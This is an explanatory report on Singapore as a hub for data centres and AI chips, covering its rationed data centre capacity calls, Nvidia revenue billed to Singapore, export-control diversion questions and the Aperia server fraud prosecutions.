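# Singapore as a hub for data centres and AI chips: power limits, Nvidia billing and export controls

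## Data centres and state spending on compute: the 2019 pause and the rationed return

Singapore is a city-state of about six million people at the southern tip of the Malay Peninsula, and one of Asia's main centres for shipping, finance and data storage. It also plays a large part in the trade in AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips. Buyers usually get them inside a server, a computer that sits in a rack in a data centre. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro often build eight chips into each server.

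In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, argued that China could use the chips to design weapons and speed up military decisions. The controls created a motive for diversion, which means moving controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed.

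Singapore has four roles in the AI chip trade. Its data centres run chips, companies have Nvidia invoices sent there, servers pass through on their way elsewhere, and companies register there while operating abroad. The invoices account for up to a fifth of Nvidia's revenue, although Nvidia physically delivers few chips to the country. A firm with a Singapore address can pay a Singapore invoice for servers that run in Malaysia, so a figure for one role does not show the size of the others.

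The government has the firmest grip on the chips that run in Singapore, because they need land and electricity, and it rations both.

### The pause of 2019

Singapore's climate makes it an unlikely data centre hub. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and removing that heat takes more power in a hot, humid climate. Janil Puthucheary, then a senior minister of state, acknowledged in a May 2024 speech that nothing about the local temperature or humidity would suggest the country as a location (*Opening Remarks by SMS Janil Puthucheary at ATxSummit Digital Sustainability Forum*). Operators came anyway for the political stability and reliable infrastructure.

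Singapore's data centre capacity grew quickly in the late 2010s. Chan Chun Sing, then trade minister, told Parliament in February 2021 that the government had approved 14 data centres on industrial State land in the previous five years, with 768 megawatts (MW) of capacity for computing equipment (Chan, 2021, *Written reply to PQ on new data centres*). In the five years before that, it had approved 12, with 307 MW. The average site grew from about 26 MW to 55 MW, while the number of sites hardly changed.

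Growth at that rate conflicted with the country's climate commitments. Singapore generates nearly all its electricity from natural gas, so a new data centre on the grid adds emissions. Puthucheary said data centres accounted for 7% of national electricity use and 82% of the information and communications sector's emissions. He weighed those figures against Singapore's commitments that its emissions would peak by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050.

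The government could stop the growth without passing a law because it was the landlord. Chan explained that it had stopped releasing State land for data centres and stopped allowing new ones on State land that companies already held. It told the industry in 2019. Chan was answering an MP who had asked whether there was a moratorium and when the government had announced it.

Construction continued during the pause because operators could still finish sites that already had authorisation, as the trade publication Data Center Dynamics noted. *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (Gan, 2022) put capacity at about 1,000 MW across more than 70 data centres in 2021, and the published figure had risen to 1.4 gigawatts (GW) by 2024. The large approvals of the late 2010s probably account for much of that increase.

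The pause removed the next round of sites. Demand kept growing, vacant space became scarce and rents rose to among the highest in the world. Operators who needed large blocks of power looked to Johor, the Malaysian state joined to Singapore by a causeway. By February 2025 Johor had 11 data centre projects with a total capacity of 2,248 MW, more than all of Singapore, according to Malaysia's trade minister in The Star's *Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025).

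That comparison counts capacity rather than use. The minister said data centres across Malaysia were using 434.5 MW at the end of 2024, so most of Johor's capacity was still empty or unbuilt. The pause also explains only part of Johor's growth. Johor has cheaper land and more room on its grid, and demand for AI computing took off after Singapore had reopened. The pause gave Johor a head start, and Singapore allowed so little new capacity afterwards that operators had little reason to come back.

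### The pilot call of 2022

The review that accompanied the pause ended around the start of 2022. Gan, who had succeeded Chan as trade minister, wrote that Singapore would still welcome data centres but would be "more selective". It selected them through a competition run by the Economic Development Board (EDB), which courts foreign investors, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media.

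Before the launch, *Building Green Data Centres* (2022), by the law firm Rajah & Tann, reported market talk of only 60 MW for at most three companies. The call for applications opened on 20 July 2022 and closed on 21 November. Its main technical criterion was power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean that cooling, lighting and electrical losses took no power at all. IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) asked for 1.3 or better at full load, together with the Platinum grade of Green Mark, Singapore's certificate for green buildings.

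Applicants also had to show how they would cut emissions and what they would bring to the economy besides the building. Neither requirement had a published threshold, which left the agencies wide discretion.

The agencies received more than 20 proposals and, on 14 July 2023, awarded about 80 MW to four of them. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2023) lists the winners as Microsoft; Equinix, an American company that rents out data centre space; GDS, a Chinese company in the same business; and a consortium of AirTrunk, an Australian data centre operator, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Chinese companies had a share in two of the four awards, nine months after the United States restricted chip sales to China.

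The awards averaged 20 MW, and the data centres have been slow to open. Equinix expects to open its site by the end of 2026, according to *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* (Koh, 2026). That would be more than three years after the award. *Singapore's DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore* (News Hub Asia) reported that DayOne, formerly the international arm of GDS, has a 20 MW site whose first phase is also due in 2026.

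### The Green Data Centre Roadmap

On 30 May 2024 the government announced the Green Data Centre Roadmap, promising at least 300 MW of additional capacity in the near term, more than the pilot had offered. According to EDB, another 200 MW would go only to operators that used green energy. These additions would come on top of the existing 1.4 GW in more than 70 data centres. Puthucheary saw no reason to stop at 200 MW if operators could run on clean power.

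The roadmap also set targets for data centres that already exist. Rajah & Tann's *Singapore's Green Data Centre Roadmap* (2024) summarised them:

- Within ten years every data centre in Singapore should reach a PUE of 1.3 or lower at full load, the standard that the pilot had demanded of new ones.
- Every data centre should use only energy-efficient computing equipment.
- Water use should fall to 2.0 cubic metres per megawatt-hour or less. The median for large sites was 2.2 in 2021.

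Most of the PUE gain has to come from cooling. One method is to run the rooms hotter, and IMDA published a standard for this in 2023. Another is liquid cooling, which carries heat away from the chips in a fluid. The roadmap's guidance is that air alone is enough for racks that draw less than 20 kilowatts (kW), and denser racks need liquid. An eight-chip AI server draws about 10 kW, so two of them bring a rack to that limit.

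PUE measures only the overhead, so a hall of idle or wasteful servers can have an excellent PUE. Singapore therefore added SS 715 in 2025, a standard for the equipment itself that aims to cut its energy use by at least 30%, according to IMDA's *Green Data Centre (DC) Roadmap*.

For existing sites, these remain aims supported by grants. The government plans to back them with legislation. The Edge Singapore reported in May 2026 that a Digital Infrastructure Act would raise the minimum sustainability standards for data centres. The Act was still a proposal in August.

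### The second call and Jurong Island

The agencies had hoped in July 2023 to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months, but the second call opened 29 months later, on 1 December 2025, with at least 200 MW on offer. EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) lowered the maximum PUE to 1.25 and required winners to draw at least half their power from eligible green sources, whereas the pilot had asked only for proposals on clean energy. The only eligible sources are biomethane, low-carbon ammonia or hydrogen, fuel cells that capture their carbon, and solar panels on the building's vertical surfaces. None of these can yet supply power cheaply at the scale of a large data centre, so the condition carries technical risk for the operators.

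On 21 August 2026 the agencies provisionally allocated 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, again from more than 20 proposals. All four rent space to other companies, so the award does not show whose chips will run there. They must all build on Jurong Island, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026).

Jurong Island, Singapore's petrochemical complex, is attractive for data centres because new fuels would arrive there first. In October 2025 EDB and the state industrial landlord, JTC, set aside 20 hectares of the island for a data centre park and close to 300 hectares for new energy sources such as ammonia and hydrogen. EDB says the park could eventually hold up to 700 MW, or 35 MW per hectare. The August awards take up less than a third of that capacity.

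The two calls have together released about 280 MW since the pause began in 2019. The government approved 768 MW in the five years that Chan reported on. The Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme is a separate route for companies with "uniquely differentiated value propositions", as defined in the EDB terms, and any capacity granted through it would add to the 280 MW.

Very little of the 280 MW is running yet. In a parliamentary reply in February 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information gave the national total as more than 1.4 GW in more than 70 data centres (MDDI, 2026), the same figure as in May 2024.

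### How many chips 300 MW could hold

We can roughly estimate how many chips the roadmap's 300 MW could power by assuming that this figure is the total power of the new data centres and that their PUE is 1.3. We also assume that the sites hold only eight-chip servers of the Nvidia H100 generation, all running at full load and drawing 10 kW each.

Dividing 300 MW by 1.3 leaves about 231 MW for computing. At 10 kW each, that supplies about 23,100 servers, or 185,000 chips.

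The first assumption matters most. Singapore's ministers have usually counted capacity as power for the computing equipment alone, and BMI's *Singapore Green Data Centre Roadmap Unlikely To Preserve Its Leadership* (2024) treats the 300 MW the same way. If that is right, overhead power is additional to the 300 MW, and the number of chips is higher.

| Meaning of "300 MW" | PUE | Power for computing | Servers | AI chips |
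|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total power | 1.3 | 231 MW | 23,100 | 185,000 |
| Total power | 1.25 | 240 MW | 24,000 | 192,000 |
| Computing equipment only | 1.3 | 300 MW (390 MW in total) | 30,000 | 240,000 |

All three results are upper limits, because real data centres also power storage and network equipment, and much of Singapore's capacity serves banks, shops and cloud customers that do not need AI chips. Newer chips each draw more power, so the same power supply can run fewer of them, though each does more work.

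The second call's stricter PUE requirement adds only about 7,000 chips, or 4%. For a country short of power, the size of the allocation therefore matters far more than small further gains in efficiency.

The 280 MW from Singapore's two calls is small by world standards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2 in the United States, had 946 MW of power for computing equipment. Singapore's 280 MW would be less than a third of that. Colossus 2 equals about two thirds of Singapore's total of 1.4 GW, which is spread over more than 70 buildings averaging about 20 MW each.

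### Public money for compute

Private operators build the data centres, but the government also buys computing power, or "compute", for researchers and local firms. The second National AI Strategy (NAIS 2.0) was published in December 2023, during a worldwide shortage of AI chips. According to Smart Nation Singapore, the government's digital programme, one aim was to "significantly increase" the high-performance compute available in Singapore. EDB listed closer partnerships with chipmakers and cloud providers among the ways to do this.

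In the 2024 Budget, Lawrence Wong, then finance minister, set aside at least S$1 billion (about US$740 million) over five years for the strategy, covering compute, talent and industry development, according to ZDNET's *Singapore looks to accelerate AI development with investment in compute and talent*. On 1 March 2024 the communications minister, Josephine Teo, announced up to S$500 million to secure advanced chips for the public and private sectors, EDB reported. Both announcements cover compute, so the S$500 million is probably part of the S$1 billion.

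Smart Nation Singapore's *National AI Strategy* describes the Enterprise Compute Initiative, for which the 2025 Budget set aside up to S$150 million. The money is meant to help companies that want to use AI, but have no reason to own chips, to get cloud computing and expert advice. Under schemes like this, the state pays for access, and the chips may sit in any data centre the cloud provider chooses.

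These are all announced sums, and two are maximums, given as "up to" a figure. The clearest sign of actual spending is ASPIRE 2B, a supercomputer that the National Supercomputing Centre launched on 8 June 2026. It has four times the capacity of the national research machines before it, according to NSCC Singapore's *Singapore Launches Next-Generation Supercomputer to Scale AI* (2026). Mothership (2026) reported that it stands at Nanyang Technological University and contains about 1,500 Nvidia H200 chips. Teo said at the launch that researchers could now run work in Singapore that they used to send overseas, according to Bernama, Malaysia's news agency.

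The centre rates the machine at 115 petaFLOPS, or 115 million billion calculations a second. This figure presumably measures the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation. The same chips run AI models much faster, because AI work tolerates less precise numbers. Even so, the machine is modest. At eight chips and 10 kW per server, its 1,500 chips need less than 2 MW, under 1% of what the state promised private operators in the roadmap. The launch confirms that the state bought chips, but not how much of the S$500 million it has used.

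In February 2026 the government set up a National AI Council under Wong, by then prime minister, and in May it revised the strategy. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* said that access to compute had improved since the shortages of 2023 but that future supply was uncertain. It named the second call, the Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme and ASPIRE 2B as the ways to expand access. All three depend on imported chips, and the US licence rule of November 2026 has since made the supply of those chips uncertain.

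### The argument over rationing

Analysts doubted from the start that the roadmap would restore Singapore's position. The research firm BMI said so in the title of its analysis the day after the launch. GovInsider's *Is Singapore doing enough in the data centre race?* compared the allocations with the single sites of 100 MW or more that rivals were building, and noted that the roadmap did not try to make Singapore a centre for training AI models. The criticism is fair on scale, because an operator that wins 50 MW every few years cannot build as much in Singapore as it can in Johor. Its engineers, suppliers and network links may also move to the larger site.

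The government replies that it never meant to compete on scale. In Chan's words, it wants "quality, not quantity", and it treats its climate targets as fixed. When an MP asked whether a one-third increase in capacity was still compatible with its climate targets, Gan (2025) replied in *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise* that the extra 300 MW was in line with projections for emissions to peak in 2028.

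The reply is more convincing for some kinds of computing than for others. Training a large model can happen almost anywhere with cheap power, but a bank's payment system must respond quickly, and some data must stay in the country by law or contract. *Singapore plays premium data centre game as Johor, Batam take on scale* (Young, 2026) cites analysts who described a division of labour along these lines, with the Indonesian island of Batam as a second outlet for bulk capacity. They considered 50 MW modest for the largest AI data centres but significant for other uses. According to EDB, the winners of the pilot call had proposed linking their Singapore sites with data centres offshore.

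That division works only while Singapore has room for the work that must be done there. Under EDB's timetable, the agencies will wait until 2028, 18 to 24 months after the August 2026 awards, to review whether a third call is needed. If there were a third call and its winners took as long to build as Equinix has, their first chips would start running in the early 2030s.

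## Why so much of Nvidia's revenue was billed to Singapore

Companies buy far more Nvidia chips through Singapore than its data centres could run. In fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion of its $130.5 billion revenue, or 18%, to addresses in Singapore. If all of that had been spent on H100-generation chips at an assumed $30,000 each, it would have bought about 790,000. In eight-chip servers, those chips would draw close to 1 GW. Singapore's data centres have a total capacity of 1.4 GW, and had already reached 1 GW before the AI boom began.

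Nearly all the goods went elsewhere, but many people took the billing figure as a sign that Singapore was supplying China.

### One sale, several countries

Most users get Nvidia's chips through another company. Nvidia calls the firms that buy from it directly, such as server makers and distributors, its direct customers. Cloud providers and other businesses that buy through them are indirect customers. An invented but typical sale might run like this:

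1. An American server maker orders chips and has Nvidia send the invoice to its Singapore subsidiary, which does the purchasing for the whole group.
2. Nvidia ships the chips to a factory in Taiwan, which builds them into servers.
3. The server maker delivers the servers to a data centre in Malaysia.
4. A Japanese company rents the servers and uses them from Tokyo.

Until mid-2025, Nvidia would have recorded this sale under Singapore, the billing location. Nvidia would now record it under the United States, where the server maker has its headquarters. Taiwan, Malaysia and Japan would not appear under either method. Nvidia warns beside its tables that the end customer and the shipping location may be different.

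### How the figure grew

Nvidia's annual and quarterly reports give the following series.

| Period | Billed to Singapore | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | $2.3 billion | $27.0 billion | 8% |
| Fiscal 2024 | $6.8 billion | $60.9 billion | 11% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $23.7 billion | $130.5 billion | 18% |
| Quarter to October 2023 | $2.7 billion | $18.1 billion | 15% |
| Quarter to October 2024 | $7.7 billion | $35.1 billion | 22% |
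| Quarter to April 2025 | $9.0 billion | $44.1 billion | 20% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | $10.2 billion | $46.7 billion | 22% |

Singapore's 15% share of Nvidia's revenue in late 2023 was the first to attract attention, and some readers assumed the chips were delivered there. Data Center Dynamics reported that Nvidia was shipping a surprising amount to Singapore, and calculated that the country had spent $600 per person on Nvidia chips in one quarter, compared with $60 in the United States. A Maybank analyst told CNBC that Singapore's many data centres were the likely reason. Data Center Dynamics doubted that, because the existing sites were mostly full and the government had just awarded only 80 MW of new capacity. In its report for that quarter, Nvidia had said only that it assigned revenue by the customer's billing location.

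During 2024 Nvidia began noting that most of the goods behind the Singapore figure were shipped elsewhere and that shipments to Singapore were "insignificant". For fiscal 2025 it put those shipments at less than 2% of total revenue, or less than $2.6 billion. So at least $21.1 billion (89%) of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore was for goods shipped to other countries.

Nvidia says customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing. That explains the gap between billing and shipping, but not why billing to Singapore rose tenfold in two years while Nvidia's total revenue rose less than fivefold. The trade site Wccftech noted that Nvidia had given no specific reasons, and itself suggested tax and logistics. Those reasons are plausible for large groups but unconfirmed.

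### The DeepSeek suspicion

The figure became a political issue in January 2025, after DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, China, released R1. The model performed as well as American ones in some respects, and the company promoted it as cheap. *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says* (Gao and Heijmans, 2025) reported that US officials had begun to look into whether DeepSeek had bought restricted Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore. Nvidia's latest quarterly report attributed 22% of revenue to Singapore, which seemed consistent with that suspicion.

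Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry responded on 1 February with its *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025). The ministry quoted Nvidia's statement that shipments to Singapore were insignificant. Nvidia had also told the ministry that many customers used their Singapore entities to buy chips for products going to the United States and other Western countries, and that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. The ministry's account of where the chips went therefore came entirely from Nvidia, which had its own interest in the answer.

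On 18 February Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore had made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2024. That was less than about $350 million, against $7.7 billion billed to Singapore. Major enterprises and the government used most of the products delivered there. Tan said the government had found this separation between billing and shipping "so far from our checks", which suggests that it had by then looked for itself. His figure is compatible with Nvidia's 2% because the two cover different periods.

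Both are good evidence that Singapore held no vast hidden stock of chips, but weaker evidence about whether chips passed through the country. Nvidia often ships to a factory, so if the percentages count only its own shipments, they leave out any server that a factory abroad builds and then sends through Singapore.

### Testing the 99% claim

In May 2025, Nvidia said in its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to April that over 99% of the "controlled Data Center compute revenue" billed to Singapore was for orders from US-based customers. It repeated the claim for the quarter to July, when it billed $10.2 billion to Singapore. Even if all of that had been for controlled products, customers based outside the US would have accounted for less than $102 million.

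The 99% figure covers only "controlled" chips, meaning those above the performance thresholds in the US export rules, such as the H100, H200 and B200. It excludes gaming chips and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. Nvidia does not publish how much of its Singapore billing was for controlled chips. The written version of the claim is safer to rely on than the one Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, gave investors in August. She left out "controlled" and applied the 99% to all data centre compute revenue, according to the transcript of Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

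The bigger weakness is that "customers" can include server makers. Dell and Supermicro are American, so an order from either could count towards the 99% wherever it sold the servers next. The servers in Singapore's fraud case came from these two companies. Nvidia has not defined "customers" in this claim, but it wrote "end customers" when it later estimated who finally used the chips it sold to Taiwanese companies. The Singapore figure therefore probably covers only the first buyer. It cannot rule out AI chips going from Singapore to China, although Wccftech concluded that it did.

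### Did Chinese groups buy through Singapore?

Sceptics suspected that some of the customers billed in Singapore were Chinese companies. The most detailed case was a June 2025 post about the H20 chip, *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship*, by the pseudonymous blogger kakashiii111. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April, before the US government began requiring a licence for them. It billed $5.5 billion to China that quarter, so if all the H20 invoices had gone there, only $0.9 billion would remain for its other products. Billing to Singapore rose by almost $3 billion in the same quarter, well above its usual growth. The blogger inferred that Chinese groups had bought at least $1 billion of H20s through Singapore subsidiaries, and guessed that the buyers were ByteDance, Tencent or Alibaba.

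The jump proves little, partly because about half of it only reversed a $1.4 billion drop in billing to Singapore the quarter before. Nvidia also sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China in the following quarter, so the blogger was wrong to assume that only Chinese companies buy them.

Nvidia later provided better evidence. In November 2025 it switched from sorting revenue by billing location to sorting it by the location of customers' headquarters, and restated earlier periods to match. The two methods can be compared for the April and July quarters. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives the April figures by headquarters, and the July figures can be calculated by subtraction from the company's nine-month totals.

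| Revenue in $ billions | April 2025, by billing | April 2025, by headquarters | July 2025, by billing | July 2025, by headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.7 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 32.9 |
| Singapore | 9.0 | in "Other" | 10.2 | in "Other" |
| Taiwan | 7.2 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| China with Hong Kong | 5.5 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Other | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

In the April quarter, companies headquartered in China bought $9.7 billion of Nvidia products, but Nvidia billed only $5.5 billion to addresses in China, so it must have billed at least $4.1 billion of their purchases elsewhere. The next quarter, Nvidia sold no H20s to China-based customers and the gap shrank to $1.2 billion, as one would expect if Chinese groups had been paying for many of their H20s from abroad.

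The sceptics were right that Chinese groups paid from outside China, and probably right that they paid through Singapore. Nvidia billed only $1.6 billion to the countries under "Other" in the April quarter. Unless Chinese groups also paid through American or Taiwanese addresses, at least $2.5 billion of their purchases went through Singapore. Some probably did, since large Chinese companies have American subsidiaries, so the sum remains uncertain.

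The H20 needed no export licence until 9 April 2025, so a Chinese group could lawfully pay for the chips in Singapore and receive them in China. Billing such sales to Singapore does not amount to smuggling, and Nvidia counts that quarter's $4.6 billion of H20 sales as shipments to China.

The July figures also give Nvidia's account some support. American revenue was $9.4 billion higher when measured by customers' headquarters than by billing location, close to the $10.2 billion billed to Singapore. American companies therefore probably accounted for most of that quarter's Singapore invoices.

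### Reporting by headquarters

Nvidia said the new method gave a better picture of where its revenue came from, but kakashiii111 considered it an accounting trick to hide awkward export flows. According to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, however, the change raised reported revenue from China for fiscal 2025 from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion, which would be odd if the company were trying to hide sales to China.

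The complaint about lost information is fairer, because Nvidia dropped the Singapore row and the notes on shipments to Singapore and on American customers. In the quarter to April 2026, it included customers headquartered in Singapore under "Other", which made up $1.3 billion of its $81.6 billion revenue. Outsiders can no longer see how much Nvidia bills to Singapore, or repeat the comparison above for any quarter after July 2025.

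Sorting revenue by headquarters also hides the end users when the buyer is a server maker, and many server makers are Taiwanese. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data centre revenue from Taiwanese companies was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Its total revenue from Taiwanese companies was $42.3 billion, so the other 24% could be as much as $10 billion. Nvidia does not break down that 24% by country.

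Rented chips are even harder to trace. Spring, the Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company ByteDance, rented Nvidia chips in Norway. Nvidia's customer was whoever had bought the hardware, so ByteDance would not appear in this revenue under either method. US export rules depend on where a company's ultimate parent is based as well as on the company's own address.

### What billing data can show about diversion

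Diversion usually happens after the sale Nvidia records. A server maker's invoice looks the same whether its customer installs the servers or sends them on to China. A sudden change in billing, such as Singapore's tenfold rise, is a reason to ask who the new buyers are. To establish diversion, investigators need records that track the hardware, such as delivery papers and serial numbers, and someone has to check whether the servers are in the data centre the buyer declared.

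A low Singapore figure would not have ruled out smuggling either. If Nvidia bills a chip to a server maker's American address and a smuggler later moves the finished server through Singapore, the sale adds nothing to Singapore's total.

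## The server fraud prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

Singapore's police began tracing server sales in February 2025, after an anonymous tip-off. By mid-November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies in connection with servers from Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus, but had announced no convictions. All the charges are under Singapore law, and prosecutors do not have to show that anyone broke US export controls.

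### The offence

A company that orders AI servers usually has to tell the server maker who will use them. Singapore's main charge in the server case, under section 424B of the Penal Code, applies to anyone who "fraudulently or dishonestly" makes a false representation in connection with a contract for goods or services. Prosecutors must prove that the buyer dishonestly made a false statement about the end user. They do not have to prove that the servers contained controlled chips or ended up in China.

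Parliament deliberately made the offence broad. Under the older law on cheating, prosecutors had to show that the offender had deceived a victim. In cases such as the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, it was hard to identify who had relied on the false figures. Rajah & Tann's *New Penal Code Offence* (2023) explains that section 424B drops this requirement and also covers false statements that were not material to the deal. A buyer could therefore be guilty even if the server maker suspected the truth and sold the servers anyway. The maximum penalty for each charge is 20 years in prison, a fine or both, though a company can only be fined.

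The section came into force on 28 July 2023, and the earliest statements in the server case date from November 2023. Prosecutors could not have used the section if the deals had happened a few months earlier.

### The first charges and the March 2025 account

On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations, seized records and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). They were investigating 22 individuals and companies. The next day prosecutors charged three men: Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, both Singaporeans, and Li Ming, a Chinese national.

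Li allegedly told a server maker in 2023 that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user. Wei and Woon allegedly assured a supplier in 2024 that its servers would go only to the authorised recipient. The court documents did not name the suppliers and referred to the servers only as "the items", according to The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case*.

On 3 March, K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. He did not know whether they had stayed there. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), he said that, based on preliminary information, the servers might contain Nvidia chips under US export control. He also said that the case was unrelated to speculation about evading the controls and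 that no government had asked for it, though Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for information.

At that point Shanmugam thought the accused might have deceived Singapore's agencies by giving a false final destination on customs documents. The fraud charges have since focused on what the accused told their suppliers. A false statement to a supplier is probably easier to prove. To show that a declared destination was false, investigators have to find out where the servers went. If a buyer claimed to be the end user and then resold the servers, a record of the resale could be enough to disprove the claim, though prosecutors would still have to prove dishonesty.

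On 6 March prosecutors brought a second fraud charge against both Wei and Woon, this time over statements to Supermicro. They also charged Li under the Computer Misuse Act, as Chua (2025) reported in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*. Prosecutors accused Li of using another company's bank account without authority to move money for Luxuriate Your Life.

At a bail hearing a week later, prosecutors put the sums involved at about $250 million for Wei and Woon and $140 million for Li, or $390 million in total. The court set bail at S$1 million for Li, S$800,000 for Wei and S$600,000 for Woon, according to *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* (Devaraj, 2025).

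If an eight-chip server cost about $300,000, $390 million would have bought about 1,300 servers with 10,400 chips, roughly seven times as many chips as Singapore's new research supercomputer has. But $390 million is under 2% of the $23.7 billion that Nvidia billed to Singapore in fiscal 2025, so the case cannot account for much of that billing, even if every allegation is true.

### The case widens in 2026

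The court adjourned the three cases to 7 March 2025 and then to 2 May. On 2 April 2026, more than a year after the first charges, prosecutors charged a fourth defendant, Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International. Wei had been the company's chief executive and Woon its head of sales. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), Lim, Wei and Woon conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to falsely tell Dell's Singapore branch that Aperia International would be the end user.

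In July prosecutors added more fraud charges, accused Wei, Woon and Lim of money laundering and charged companies for the first time. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) lists Dell, Supermicro and Asus as the suppliers that the Aperia executives allegedly misled. The four companies charged are Luxuriate Your Life and the three members of the Aperia Group: Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II).

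Li allegedly told Supermicro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them to other companies, and that he was an employee of the firm. Police say he controlled it. Section 424B does not require a lie to have made a difference, so the alleged lie about his job could be an offence even if Supermicro would have sold him the servers anyway.

The laundering charges concern money that the executives allegedly made from the sales. Police say that Wei put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds into a house he bought for about S$55 million, and received another S$3.2 million of proceeds in his bank accounts. Woon and Lim allegedly received about S$1 million each. The police have blocked any sale of the house and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. The alleged proceeds total about S$43 million, or US$33 million. That would be 13% of the $250 million that prosecutors mentioned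 in 2025, which is a large personal return on reselling hardware, but the later charges may cover more sales.

The fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, was a director of Superphi, a Singapore firm, and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. *Nvidia chips fraud* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi, one for each transaction, on 13 November 2026, but *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) gives the date as 12 November. Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000 or both.

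If the price was $300,000 per server, the 917 servers cost about $275 million. That is close to the $250 million in Wei and Woon's cases, so Shi's companies may have bought most of the servers that Aperia obtained. The charges against Shi depend on the case against Aperia, because the servers were criminal proceeds only if Aperia committed fraud.

With Superphi and NJ Global Financial, AsiaOne counts six companies before the courts. The five individuals face 75 charges between them.

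| Accused | Position | Fraud charges | Other charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 | 3 for money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia Group | 8 | 1 for money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 | 1 for money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 | 3, including fraudulent trading |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director, Superphi | None | 41 for money laundering |

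Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting every charge. Their lawyers said in July that the charges concerned commercial transactions with suppliers and customers in the United States and elsewhere, which had to comply with several countries' rules. They asked the authorities to take "the regulatory flux" into account (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). US chip rules did change repeatedly in 2023 and 2024. That might help the defence argue that its clients were confused rather than dishonest, but it would not explain why a company called itself the end user of servers it meant to resell.

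Wei and the companies had pre-trial conferences scheduled for 14 August. Li had not indicated a plea when The Edge Singapore reported on the July charges.

### Two accounts of Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, was part of the same police investigation from February 2025. It began as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming business, and became a large Nvidia customer. Neither Singapore nor the United States has announced charges against it.

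Singapore explained its investigation on 12 November 2026, after press reports that US authorities suspected Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of helping China get around the chip controls. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes a route much like the one in the Aperia case. Companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to declarations in Singapore.

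Officers interviewed Huang on 24 June 2025 and impounded her passport, because she lived in Hong Kong and might not have returned. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence that she had committed any offence over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, so they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day.

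It is unclear how large Alice Huang's role at Megaspeed was or how long it lasted. The ministry called her the "then-CEO", chairperson and one of the company's key controllers. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) lists her as a director from March to November 2023, whereas Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

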